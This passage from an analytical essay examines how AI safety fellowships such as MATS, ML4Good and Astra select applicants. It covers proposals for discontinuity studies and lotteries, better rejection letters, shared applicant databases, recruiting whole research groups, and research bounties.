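Thomas-Walters proposed that programmes compare the later careers of applicants just above and just below their cut-offs, using the regression discontinuity design from the grant studies. The main measure would be whether an applicant was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the second would be publications.

Researchers could find most of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so rejected applicants would not have to answer a survey. The programmes already hold the scores. But applicants gave their information to apply for admission, so a programme would need new consent or a documented legal justification, and should publish nothing about individuals. Thomas-Walters recommended adding a consent box to future forms.

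Small cohorts are the biggest practical obstacle. If 60% of near misses end up in the field, a simple comparison needs about 80 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting that a fellowship raises this share to 80%. Detecting a rise to 70% takes about 360 on each side. A full discontinuity analysis, which also has to estimate how outcomes change with scores, typically needs several times more people. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 had 63. Thomas-Walters therefore wanted programmes to pool their data, even though the result would not show which of them worked best.

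A small study can also mislead people who read "no significant difference" as "no effect". One commenter warned that a weak study could discredit a good programme this way. Another replied that a small sample can still be useful if the statistician reports the range of effects compatible with it.

MATS would be awkward to study because its mentors make the final choice, and each has a different cut-off. Researchers could compare the last person each stream took with the first it left on the waiting list. The weighted score gives a single cut-off, but most people just above it never receive an offer, so crossing it changes their chances too little. A commenter with experience of technical hiring said that panel members can use the same label for different qualities without noticing, and that new members may not share their predecessors' standards. Programmes could easily check for this by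 comparing two people's scores for the same application.

Many applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS join another fellowship, so a study comparing them with MATS participants would measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best option. That is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more places at MATS, but it would understate the combined effect of fellowships.

The answer would apply only to applicants near the cut-off. It could help MATS decide whether to grow from 120 fellows to 180, but it would not show what the programme does for its strongest fellows. The cut-off is also less arbitrary at programmes with a fixed standard. But the method only requires that applicants just above and just below the cut-off be similar, and the ML4Good selector still expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

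### The dispute over a randomised trial

A commenter who works in global health suggested that MATS run one round in which it chose participants by lottery from its best applicants, then follow those selected and those not selected for three to five years. They considered participant surveys among the weakest kinds of evidence and found it hard to believe that flagship programmes had so little other evidence.

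Kidd opposed running a trial. He expects very powerful AI soon, so he did not want to weaken even one cohort or alienate MATS's volunteer mentors. He also pointed out that the results that matter most, such as new organisations and influential research, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. He thought a trial might help people compare fellowships with other ways of spending money on AI safety, or help staff like himself decide where to work, but did not expect it to be especially valuable.

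Kidd then gave the best case for trials. MATS might be choosing badly and be able to improve quickly and cheaply. A panel of experts could avoid the long wait by judging fellows' work at the end of the programme. MATS might also show mentors convincing evidence about selection without losing their support, or chart the careers of everyone in the field.

In summer 2026, MATS could have used a lottery to draw the 126 offers from the 189 people mentors had ranked. Some mentors would have lost their first choice, but all would have received only people they had already said they would like to work with. Comparing the 126 fellows with the other 63 people could have detected a difference of about 20 percentage points. Kidd's objection would then apply only to the difference between a mentor's first and third choices. The evidence on selection suggests that this difference is usually small, but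 nobody has tested it for the most experienced mentors.

The other objection is about fairness. One commenter disliked that the best applicant could lose a place by chance at a critical point in their career. Another replied that the order of the top applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance is no less fair than a ranking presented as precise. They also suggested giving those who lost the draw a certificate saying they had been good enough.

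Thomas-Walters's case for looking back at past rounds did not depend on this argument, because doing so would take nothing from any mentor or cohort. Thomas-Walters also thought urgency was a reason to prefer it. The global health commenter supported the idea but worried that a programme could run the analysis privately with an AI agent and publish it only if the result was good. Publicly registering the measures and method beforehand would make this harder, as would having someone who does not know who was admitted classify the outcomes, but neither would help if the programme had already looked at the results.

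Kidd's objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. One commenter insisted that the programmes obviously work and that the money would be better spent on a talented manager to improve them, but that manager would still need to know which changes helped.

### If a few people matter most

MATS has long justified its demanding selection by arguing that a few people account for most of the value of research. Rocket and colleagues wrote that the programme would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* guessed that the impact of even very sharp people in the field might vary more than ten-thousandfold.

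The ML4Good selector used the same idea to argue against Thomas-Walters's proposal. In the selector's view, a course of 15 is mainly for its best three participants, who by the selector's rough estimate often have more impact than the other 12 together. A comparison around the cut-off would never include those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to lower-ranked applicants.

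In a hypothetical cohort of 60, one fellow will do as much useful work as the other 59 combined. If each ordinary fellow's work counts as 1, the exceptional fellow's counts as 59. If the programme is responsible for a fifth of everyone's work, it gains 11.8 from the ordinary fellows together and 11.8 from the exceptional one. If it is responsible for only a twentieth of the exceptional fellow's work, it gains about 3 from that person. A long tail in fellows' output therefore supports strict selection only if exceptional people depend on the programme almost as much as everyone else does.

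Founders' accounts of how much MATS mattered differ. Hobbhahn gives it full credit for Apollo's existence. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation founded by MATS alumni, told MATS that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that the programme brought it forward by more than a year. Founders who felt MATS made no difference are unlikely to appear in its publicity. Kidd also argues that the best applicants would go straight to a job if they could get one, so those who choose MATS must lack a better option. That shows MATS was their best choice at the time, but not what they would have been doing two years later without it.

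### What people in the field credit

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again, and 123 responded. MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106 of them. In one of its tables, better research or technical skills came first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. However, in the commentary under the same heading, MATS writes that people credited connections and a stronger CV more than skills, and it repeats this in its project summary.

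The last three all help people get noticed. If they are grouped together, they account for 75 of the 126 mentions, which supports the commentary. If much of MATS's value is in making good people visible to employers, the programme may affect which applicants get jobs more than how many people could do them. That would make it more likely that someone else could have filled the post. But alumni are poor judges of what caused their success, and the happiest ones are more likely to answer.

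The employment figures in the same analysis are unusable. The table lists 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at leading AI companies. Some safety teams could count as both, but it is hard to believe that every respondent worked at a leading company. The publication figures are more plausible. Every respondent from the fifth cohort had published something since MATS, compared with about a third of those from the latest cohort, who had much less time to publish.

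Coefficient Giving has surveyed a wider group. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the team that funds much of this training, reports surveys from 2020 and 2023 of people working, or likely to work, on catastrophic risks. Respondents named their four most important career influences without being given a list. Sixty percent named something the team was funding in 2023, often an open activity. Of 329 people, 82 named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours and 38 named effective altruism conferences. Six named MATS, and five named BlueDot's online course.

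Those numbers don't show that university groups work better than MATS. MATS had produced only about 160 alumni by the end of summer 2023, while university groups had been meeting for much longer and had presumably reached far more people. The survey also left out everyone who joined a group and never entered the field, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate for any group. The funder ran the survey itself and was asking about its own grants, and it had paid for some respondents' careers.

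The essay's stories show how people combine the routes. Kidd helped to run a student group, took an early online AI safety course and had two applications rejected before he joined MATS's pilot. A researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit, joined a reading group at Harvard, met one of Redwood's leaders at a retreat, and then did MATS at Redwood. In both cases, either the group or the fellowship could get sole credit for a placement that depended on both. The writer chose these people because they were doing important work, so their stories don't show how often others take the same steps without success.

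The essay's general argument is that someone who persuades an equally able friend to take up useful work roughly doubles their own contribution. This is true only if the friend would not have done the work anyway. The survey and stories make it very likely that some participants would not have, but they cannot show whether the share is one in five or one in fifty.

### Comparing selective and open programmes

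None of these figures compares the two routes. MATS's 80% and BlueDot's 25% cover different kinds of job, after different lengths of time, for people with very different starting points. A programme that chose the most promising 5% of applicants would have a high placement rate even if it taught them nothing.

Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people and raises their chance of working in AI safety from 60% to 80%. An open course takes 1,000 people and raises theirs from 4% to 6%. Each adds 20 people to the field, yet the fellowship can advertise a placement rate more than 13 times as high. The open course might need less time from senior researchers, but the 20 people it adds might need more training before anyone could employ them. A fair comparison would need each program's gain, cost and mentoring hours, and some measure of the quality of the work.

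An open course that admits nearly everyone cannot compare applicants just above and below a cut-off. When it has too many applicants for one session, it could draw lots to decide who starts now and who waits for the next session, and compare the two groups during the wait. The wait would probably be a few months, which is long enough to measure whether people applied for a fellowship or joined a project, but too short for most career changes. A study of careers could compare people over several years, as Fodor and Tidmarsh did in 2024 when they surveyed people who attended effective altruism conferences and people who did not. People who sign up for a course are probably already keener, so it is better to compare how much each group changes than where each ends up.

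## Ways to waste fewer applicants without lowering the standard

Programmes could waste fewer good applicants without admitting weaker ones by sharing the work of assessment, handling rejection better, choosing differently among applicants who meet the standard, or finding more places. Most of these changes save one scarce resource by using more of another, and those that need many extra hours from experienced mentors will be the hardest to carry out.

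### Sharing assessment

Someone who applies to five fellowships usually goes through five separate assessments. MATS and Constellation have started to share a little of this work. In the 2025–26 season, applicants could use the same coding-test score and references for both MATS and Constellation's Astra fellowship, which saved them about two hours and spared each referee a second request.

Shared references may also spread an advantage that insiders already have. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* asks for at least two references and encourages applicants to include someone from Constellation's own network. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted whom its mentors would choose better than other references did. They also helped slightly to predict mentors' later ratings of fellows, but mostly repeated information from elsewhere in the application.

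A MATS fellow who had earlier received several rejections proposed that programmes write letters for strong candidates they cannot take. Each letter would describe the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, explain why they did not get a place, and recommend that other programmes fast-track them. At an hour per letter, MATS would have spent about 63 hours on its summer 2026 waiting list. If each letter saved its recipient half the work of one 15-hour application, the recipients would have saved about 470 hours in total.

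A programme gains little by writing such letters unless others write them too, and the fellow thought only the largest programmes could make them normal. Programmes would also have to trust each other's judgement. Applicants tailor their answers to each programme, so an excellent application to one may be weak evidence that the person would suit another.

A shared database would take less effort per person. Akshyae Singh complained that the Frame Fellowship had to take many steps to get names from another organisation's applicant pool, even when the applicants had agreed to share their details. The applicants then had to answer similar basic questions again on Frame's own form. Kairos hopes to solve this with Talent Commons, a database it is piloting with several American organisations. Kairos plans to include job applicants as well as programme participants, and to let people see their profiles,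 add to them or opt out. It may later add a single application form for several research programmes and track what participants go on to do. A Kairos advert on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* sought a part-time engineer to build a database connecting MATS, Horizon and 80,000 Hours, so the software was probably at an early stage.

80,000 Hours already keeps something close to a roster of candidates. For each vacancy, an AI system searches its database of more than 16,000 people and a headhunter refines the list. De Santis, in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reported 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026, and more than 40 placements since 2025. About half the people hired for these roles had never been in the database. Fellowships' lists of applicants they narrowly rejected might fill part of that gap, and 80,000 Hours was hiring someone whose work would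 include building partnerships with fellowships. Constellation has a smaller pool, which people join by filling in the half-hour form for Astra's strategy and governance stream.

Other people have suggested joint hiring rounds, with one assessment serving several employers. One professional moving into AI safety pointed to the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States. Graduates from any field took a single national assessment of basic skills such as writing and problem analysis. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. But those agencies all belonged to one government, while AI safety employers are independent and want different things. Even within MATS, the interpretability streams put the most weight on mathematics and research skill, while streams working on controlling and overseeing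 AI systems put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. Employers in a joint round could probably agree on a minimum standard more easily than on a ranking.

Shared assessment can also spread mistakes. In the earlier example, five programmes with independent errors would all reject an applicant two standard deviations above average about 37% of the time. With one shared score and the same cut-off, they would all reject that applicant 82% of the time. In practice they would go further down the list, because nobody can take five places, but one bad assessment would still do much more damage than it would if the programmes assessed applicants separately.

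Programmes can reduce this risk by sharing references and test results but judging them separately. They could also pool their judgements. The average of five independent scores, each with a correlation of 0.4 with performance, would have a correlation of about 0.7. Real reviewers tend to look for the same things, so the gain would be smaller but could still be worth having.

### Rejection letters

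In 2026 an applicant with several rejections collected rejection letters from AI safety programmes, eventually covering 26 organisations, and used an AI model to compare them. Almost every letter invited the recipient to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. A few were only a few sentences long and offered no advice. Recommending BlueDot doesn't help someone who has already finished its courses, and someone better suited to communications than research should probably not reapply to the same research fellowship.

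Some programmes treat rejected applicants much better. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one for near misses, who go on a waiting list, and one that encourages overqualified people to teach. MATS writes different letters for different stages, and one person who reached the third received long feedback on their work test, much of it written by a language model. MARS, a part-time research programme, followed up about a month later with more advice. Horizon, which trains people for policy careers, invited the top applicants it rejected from its Career Accelerator to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington. It also gave them $400 towards help with applications and put them on lists for employers.

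The reviewer then wrote two templates, one for near misses and one for people who need much more training, and planned to use them at a new AI safety group in Lisbon. The near-miss template tells applicants that they were among the strongest, lists what the programme values, and invites them to a hackathon. The other suggests where to start studying and promises to tell applicants about the next round.

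The letter for weaker applicants still says that there were many more strong applicants than places, and that the decision is not a judgement on their potential. This is kind, but it makes it harder for them to tell whether they need more training or were unlucky. The MATS fellow who proposed recommendation letters made a similar complaint about programmes that claim to be impressed by everyone they reject. A more useful letter would state which stage the applicant reached and roughly how many others got that far.

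The lead author on Constellation's letter replied to the review by asking for further suggestions. Another reader, who had worked on high-volume recruitment, recommended describing what strong candidates did that weaker ones did not. A programme has to write this only once for each stage. Individual comments take much more time, and in some countries they carry a legal risk if they suggest unlawful discrimination. The reader thought individual comments made most sense for people who had reached the final rounds.

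Nobody has shown that better letters keep more people in the field. The grant studies give some reason to expect that they would, because many applicants who narrowly missed funding stopped competing even though their work was as good as the winners'.

A large programme could cheaply test whether more detailed rejection letters lead more people to reapply. In summer 2026 MATS made no offer to 678 people who had reached the mentors. If it had sent half of them a more detailed letter and the other half its usual one, it could probably have detected a rise in the share who reapply from 25% to 35%.

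### A fixed bar or a fixed number of places

A programme with a fixed bar decides in advance what applicants need to be able to do and accepts everyone who can do it, as far as it has room. This can leave places empty, as in the ML4Good selector's example, but it suits short courses that run often. ML4Good scheduled nine-day bootcamps in France for September and October 2026, so someone who met the bar when the September course was full might have had to wait only a month.

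Promising a later place to everyone who meets the bar works less well when many more people qualify than a programme can take. If every MATS cohort left 63 people on the waiting list, as in summer 2026, and MATS promised them all later places, 189 people would be waiting after a year of three cohorts, assuming nobody dropped out. They would fill every place for the next six months. Unlike a ranking, a bar tells applicants whether they are good enough, but MATS would still need a way to choose among those who are.

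In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed that the US National Institutes of Health choose grants partly by lottery. Reviewers would identify the proposals worth funding, and the agency would then draw the winners at random. Fang and Casadevall found that among grants reviewers had placed in the best 20%, scores predicted later productivity scarcely better than chance. They also cited an Australian study which estimated that 59% of successful proposals could have missed out because of random variation in scoring.

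Range restriction accounts for some of the first result, as it does in MATS's data. An earlier analysis of more than 130,000 grants, covering a wider range of scores, did find a link between scores and productivity. The results suggest that reviewers can recognise weak proposals but have trouble ranking strong ones. Fang and Casadevall added that when grants are scarce, a single hostile reviewer can sink a proposal, so personal bias matters more. Something similar can happen in a fellowship when an applicant's chances depend on one or two mentors.

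### The effort that contests waste

Another argument for lotteries concerns the time applicants spend trying to beat each other. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modelled researchers who choose how much work to put into a grant proposal. Each researcher tries to maximise:

Payoff = (scientific value of the project + private reward) × chance of funding − (1 − k) × cost of writing

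The private reward includes prestige and promotion. Writing takes time the person could have spent on research, and k is the share of that loss they recover because writing improves their ideas. Gross and Bergstrom assume that strong proposals are easier to write for good projects, which is why a contest can identify good projects.

As grants become scarcer, researchers with good projects have to work harder for the same chance of funding or accept a smaller one. If reviewers judged perfectly and could fund only one proposal out of a great many, the research given up to write proposals would be worth as much as the winning project, and science would gain nothing. Reviewers' mistakes reduce the waste, because extra polish is then less likely to help. Prestige increases it, because researchers write more elaborate proposals to win the private reward but the same projects get funded, and science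 can lose more than it gains from the whole scheme.

In a lottery, people compete only to get into the draw. Suppose 45% of applicants qualify and 15% win. Each qualifier then has a one-in-three chance, so qualifying is worth a third as much as a certain grant, and applicants put a third as much effort into it. The waste per grant is the same as in a contest that funds 45% of proposals. The disadvantage is that the average winning project is less valuable. Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers for illustration and assumed that applicants understand their chances, so their model shows whether effort should rise or fall but not by how much.

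Fellowships also offer a private reward, since a place at MATS impresses employers. But applicants probably waste much less effort than in the model's worst case. By the earlier estimate, applying to MATS took about a quarter as much time as the fellowship itself. Timed tests also limit effort, though applicants can still practise for them.

Some programmes have tried to save applicants time by asking for less. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) announced a shorter form that should take most people under an hour, plus 15–30 minutes for each mentor. But Gross and Bergstrom note that after Australia's medical research council halved the length of one of its grant applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them. Fellowship applicants might likewise use the time they save to apply to more mentors.

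Clearer deadlines would probably help more. The MATS fellow wanted programmes to publish every stage and its deadline before applications open, and to avoid setting their deadlines for the same weekend. Someone who reads about ten mentors for 20 minutes each spends over three hours before answering any questions. Short notice favours people with free time, and publishing the dates early takes a programme almost no work.

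### What a lottery would cost

How much quality a lottery loses depends on how well selection predicts performance. If selection scores and performance have a correlation of 0.4, a programme that drew its fellows at random from the top 10% of applicants, instead of taking the top 5%, would lower their average performance from 0.83 to 0.70 standard deviations above the pool's average. It would also admit about 21% of the best 1% of performers instead of 27%, a loss of nearly a quarter. Defenders of strict selection would reasonably regard that as serious.

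A tiered lottery would lose fewer strong applicants than a simple lottery. Gross and Bergstrom modelled one in which proposals in higher tiers have a better chance, and found that its waste and quality fell between those of a contest and a simple lottery. A fellowship could give each mentor one guaranteed choice and draw the remaining places from everyone else the mentor considered good enough. The volunteer mentors whom Kidd worries about losing would also find this easier to accept than a simple lottery.

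A German foundation has tried a more radical version, holding the draw before any assessment of quality. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) examines its grants for new ideas in university teaching. In 2024, more than 6,000 people submitted a summary of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of the eligible applicants and invited them to write full proposals, and 152 won funding.

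Luebber and colleagues estimated that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if people had submitted full proposals straight away. Most of the saving came from people writing fewer full proposals, each of which took the applicant and any collaborators about 72 hours in total. The €13.1 million figure depends on applicants' guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal.

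Women made up 38% of the winners before the lottery and 47% in each of the two years after it began. But the foundation had previously considered proposals in the order they arrived, which favours people who can write one quickly, so these figures don't show how a lottery would compare with ordinary ranking. Among applicants, 50% preferred the lottery and 48% the conventional method. They liked the lottery's smaller workload but thought the conventional method was fairer and would choose better projects. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected, but Luebber and colleagues could not read them to check.

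For a fellowship, an early draw could save much more staff and applicant time than a late one. If a programme discarded half its applicants at random and then admitted the top 10% of the rest, its fellows would average 0.70, the same as if it had assessed everyone and drawn from the top 10%. It would have to assess only half as many people, but it would also turn away some excellent applicants without looking at their work, which many would find hard to accept.

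Funders have been slow to adopt lotteries for similar reasons. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, thought that agency staff and politicians found them unpalatable, and knew of only one agency, New Zealand's Health Research Council, that used one. Several others have since tried them. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* raises another concern, that applicants would develop their ideas less thoroughly. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, reducing the effort spent on proposals is partly the aim, but a newcomer may learn a good deal from writing a first research proposal carefully. A lottery would also make a fellowship less impressive to employers, which might deter people who mainly want the credential but would make the place less useful to everyone else.

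### More places

By adding a third cohort each year, MATS cuts the wait for the next one from about six months to four. But a third cohort needs more mentoring in total, so it helps only if new mentors join or existing ones are willing to take fellows more often.

Programmes could use mentors better by separating beginners from people who already do research. The commenter who wanted SPAR to concentrate on newcomers also suggested inviting applicants with several publications to become mentors. ML4Good similarly invites overqualified applicants to teach, which frees the places they would have taken and helps to create more.

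The review of rejection letters includes a grid that sorts programmes into four stages of readiness and three kinds of work (technical research, policy and general roles). The lowest stage includes hackathons and reading groups, which people can join without applying. The middle of the grid puts SPAR and AI Safety Camp alongside full-time fellowships such as ERA. One commenter called this grouping "wild", since ERA pays its fellows and is much more competitive. A rejected applicant would need a finer grid to choose a next step, but even a rough one is more useful than a general suggestion to try again.

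Constellation has made a similar distinction in Astra's strategy and governance stream, which recruits junior AI safety staff, mid-career people from neighbouring fields, and professionals with several years in AI safety. It considers the most experienced applicants for a route without a mentor, in which Constellation staff support their work on a neglected problem.

Mentors may resist a strict division, because experienced applicants help them more with their research. Beginners who get places can also find themselves competing again, this time for jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June and classed only 6%, about four, as accessible to people early in their careers. Nearly half had explicitly senior titles. The count left out unadvertised posts and treated the leading AI companies separately, but it suggests that a newcomer needs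 more than one fellowship to become employable.

New organisations could provide some of the missing jobs. Kairos plans to open an incubator for them, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. Kairos grew from three people in January 2026 to 12 later that year, and wanted 18 by December. One commenter warned that it might have to dismiss people if it grew too quickly, and worried that it was starting too many kinds of project at once. Fast growth also takes up the time of experienced staff, who have to train everyone else.

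### From a community to an industry

*Industrializing a small field* (2026) goes further, proposing that AI safety change from a community into an industry and recruit senior people directly. Funders now mostly publish a form and wait for applications. The essay's model is Vannevar Bush, who won President Roosevelt's backing for wartime research and then personally recruited a few leading academics to bring in the rest of the physicists.

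Its main example is the work of cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. In 2010 they published a way to protect against "covert" adversaries, who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Researchers working on how to verify what others are doing with AI have adopted the idea. The essay reports finding no public sign that an AI safety funder had offered the two cryptographers money to continue. It recommends that funders offer grants to whole computer science groups and ask what they would need in order to change their focus.

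This proposal directly addresses the shortage of supervisors. A professor who brings six doctoral students into AI safety can already supervise them, while six more fellows would need a supervisor. The professor may also hire some of the people whom fellowships reject. But someone has to choose the groups, and there are few experienced grantmakers. Some professors might also relabel their existing work to get the money. Bush had the authority of a government preparing for war, which no AI safety funder has. The essay appeared only in August 2026, so there has been little time to try its approach on a large scale.

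### Research bounties

Kane, who thinks the field wastes capable people, compares programmes by signal and throughput. Signal is how much evidence taking part in a programme gives others of a person's ability to do AI safety research. Throughput is how many people it can train in a year. MATS and Astra offer strong signal and low throughput, while online courses and bootcamps do the reverse. Kane wanted something in between that did not depend on mentors or research managers.

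The proposal is a public website where researchers would post open questions and organisations would attach money to them. Anyone could try to answer one, and a good answer would earn the bounty and give the person something to show employers, especially the researcher who asked the question. The size of a bounty would help newcomers decide what to work on. Kane had avoided some questions, fearing they were dead ends for reasons an outsider couldn't see, and a $10,000 offer from Anthropic would be reassuring. Some software companies already pay bounties for programming tasks and hire people who do well at them.

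Bounties have an advantage over ordinary applications because they reward finished research. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that such contests waste less, since even the losers have done some science. They also warn that these contests tend to favour people who are already successful, and that researchers may aim at whatever measure decides the prize. Several people could also spend months on the same question when only one of them can win.

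Checking the answers is harder. A researcher who mentors at MATS replied that checking would take so long, and good questions are so hard to specify, that mentoring would probably produce more research per hour of their time. Kane accepted that the idea might add to researchers' workload. It would save the work of arranging visas, housing and office space, but it would use more of researchers' time, which is what limits fellowships.

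Kane also suggested settling bounties through a prediction market, where people bet on future events. An organisation would bet that no paper answering its question would reach a certain number of citations. Authors with such a paper would bet the opposite shortly before publishing it. If the organisation's bets kept the price of a "yes" share at 5 cents, authors could buy 10,000 shares for $500 and receive $10,000 if they were right. One commenter objected that citations favour people with academic connections, and that newcomers can't wait a year for feedback. Authors would also need money to place the bet. Kane admitted not being fully convinced by the idea.

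AI systems may make bounties more practical. When Kane wrote, in late 2025, they seemed able to remove careless submissions but not to review a paper fully. They have improved a lot since then, but people can also use them to produce many more submissions. Bounties probably work best for questions whose answers are easy to check, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests.

Bounties would also exclude people who cannot afford to work without pay. One commenter said they could accept a £40,000 salary with a likely £20,000 bounty at the end, but could not work unpaid for nine months for a likely £60,000. Nine months at that salary comes to £30,000, so a £60,000 bounty would pay as much on average if half the people who tried won it, but the other half would get nothing. As the commenter pointed out, someone could pay researchers a salary in return for a share of their winnings. But anyone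 good at predicting who would succeed might as well make grants. Small bounties for people who already have an income seem most realistic.

### The changes compared

| Change | Scarce resource it relieves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests and references | Applicants' and referees' time | MATS and Astra already share some; nobody has published the savings |
| Letters for strong rejected applicants | Reviewers' time at other programmes | Proposal only |
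| Shared databases and rosters | Employers' search time | More than 40 placements by 80,000 Hours since 2025; Talent Commons is still a pilot |
| Better rejection letters | Near misses' willingness to continue | Good examples, but no test of whether more people reapply |
| Fixed bar | Applicants' time, if qualified people can join a later course | ML4Good uses one; no published comparison with ranking |
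| Lottery above a bar | Applicants' effort and time spent on fine ranking | Gross and Bergstrom's model and tests by research funders; none by an AI safety fellowship |
| More cohorts | Office space and waiting time | MATS now runs three a year |
| Separate beginner and advanced programmes | Mentors' time | ML4Good invites overqualified applicants to teach; no outcome data |
| Recruiting whole research groups | Senior supervisors | Historical example only |
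| Research bounties | Fellowship places, but not reviewers' time | Companies use them for software; little evidence for AI safety research |
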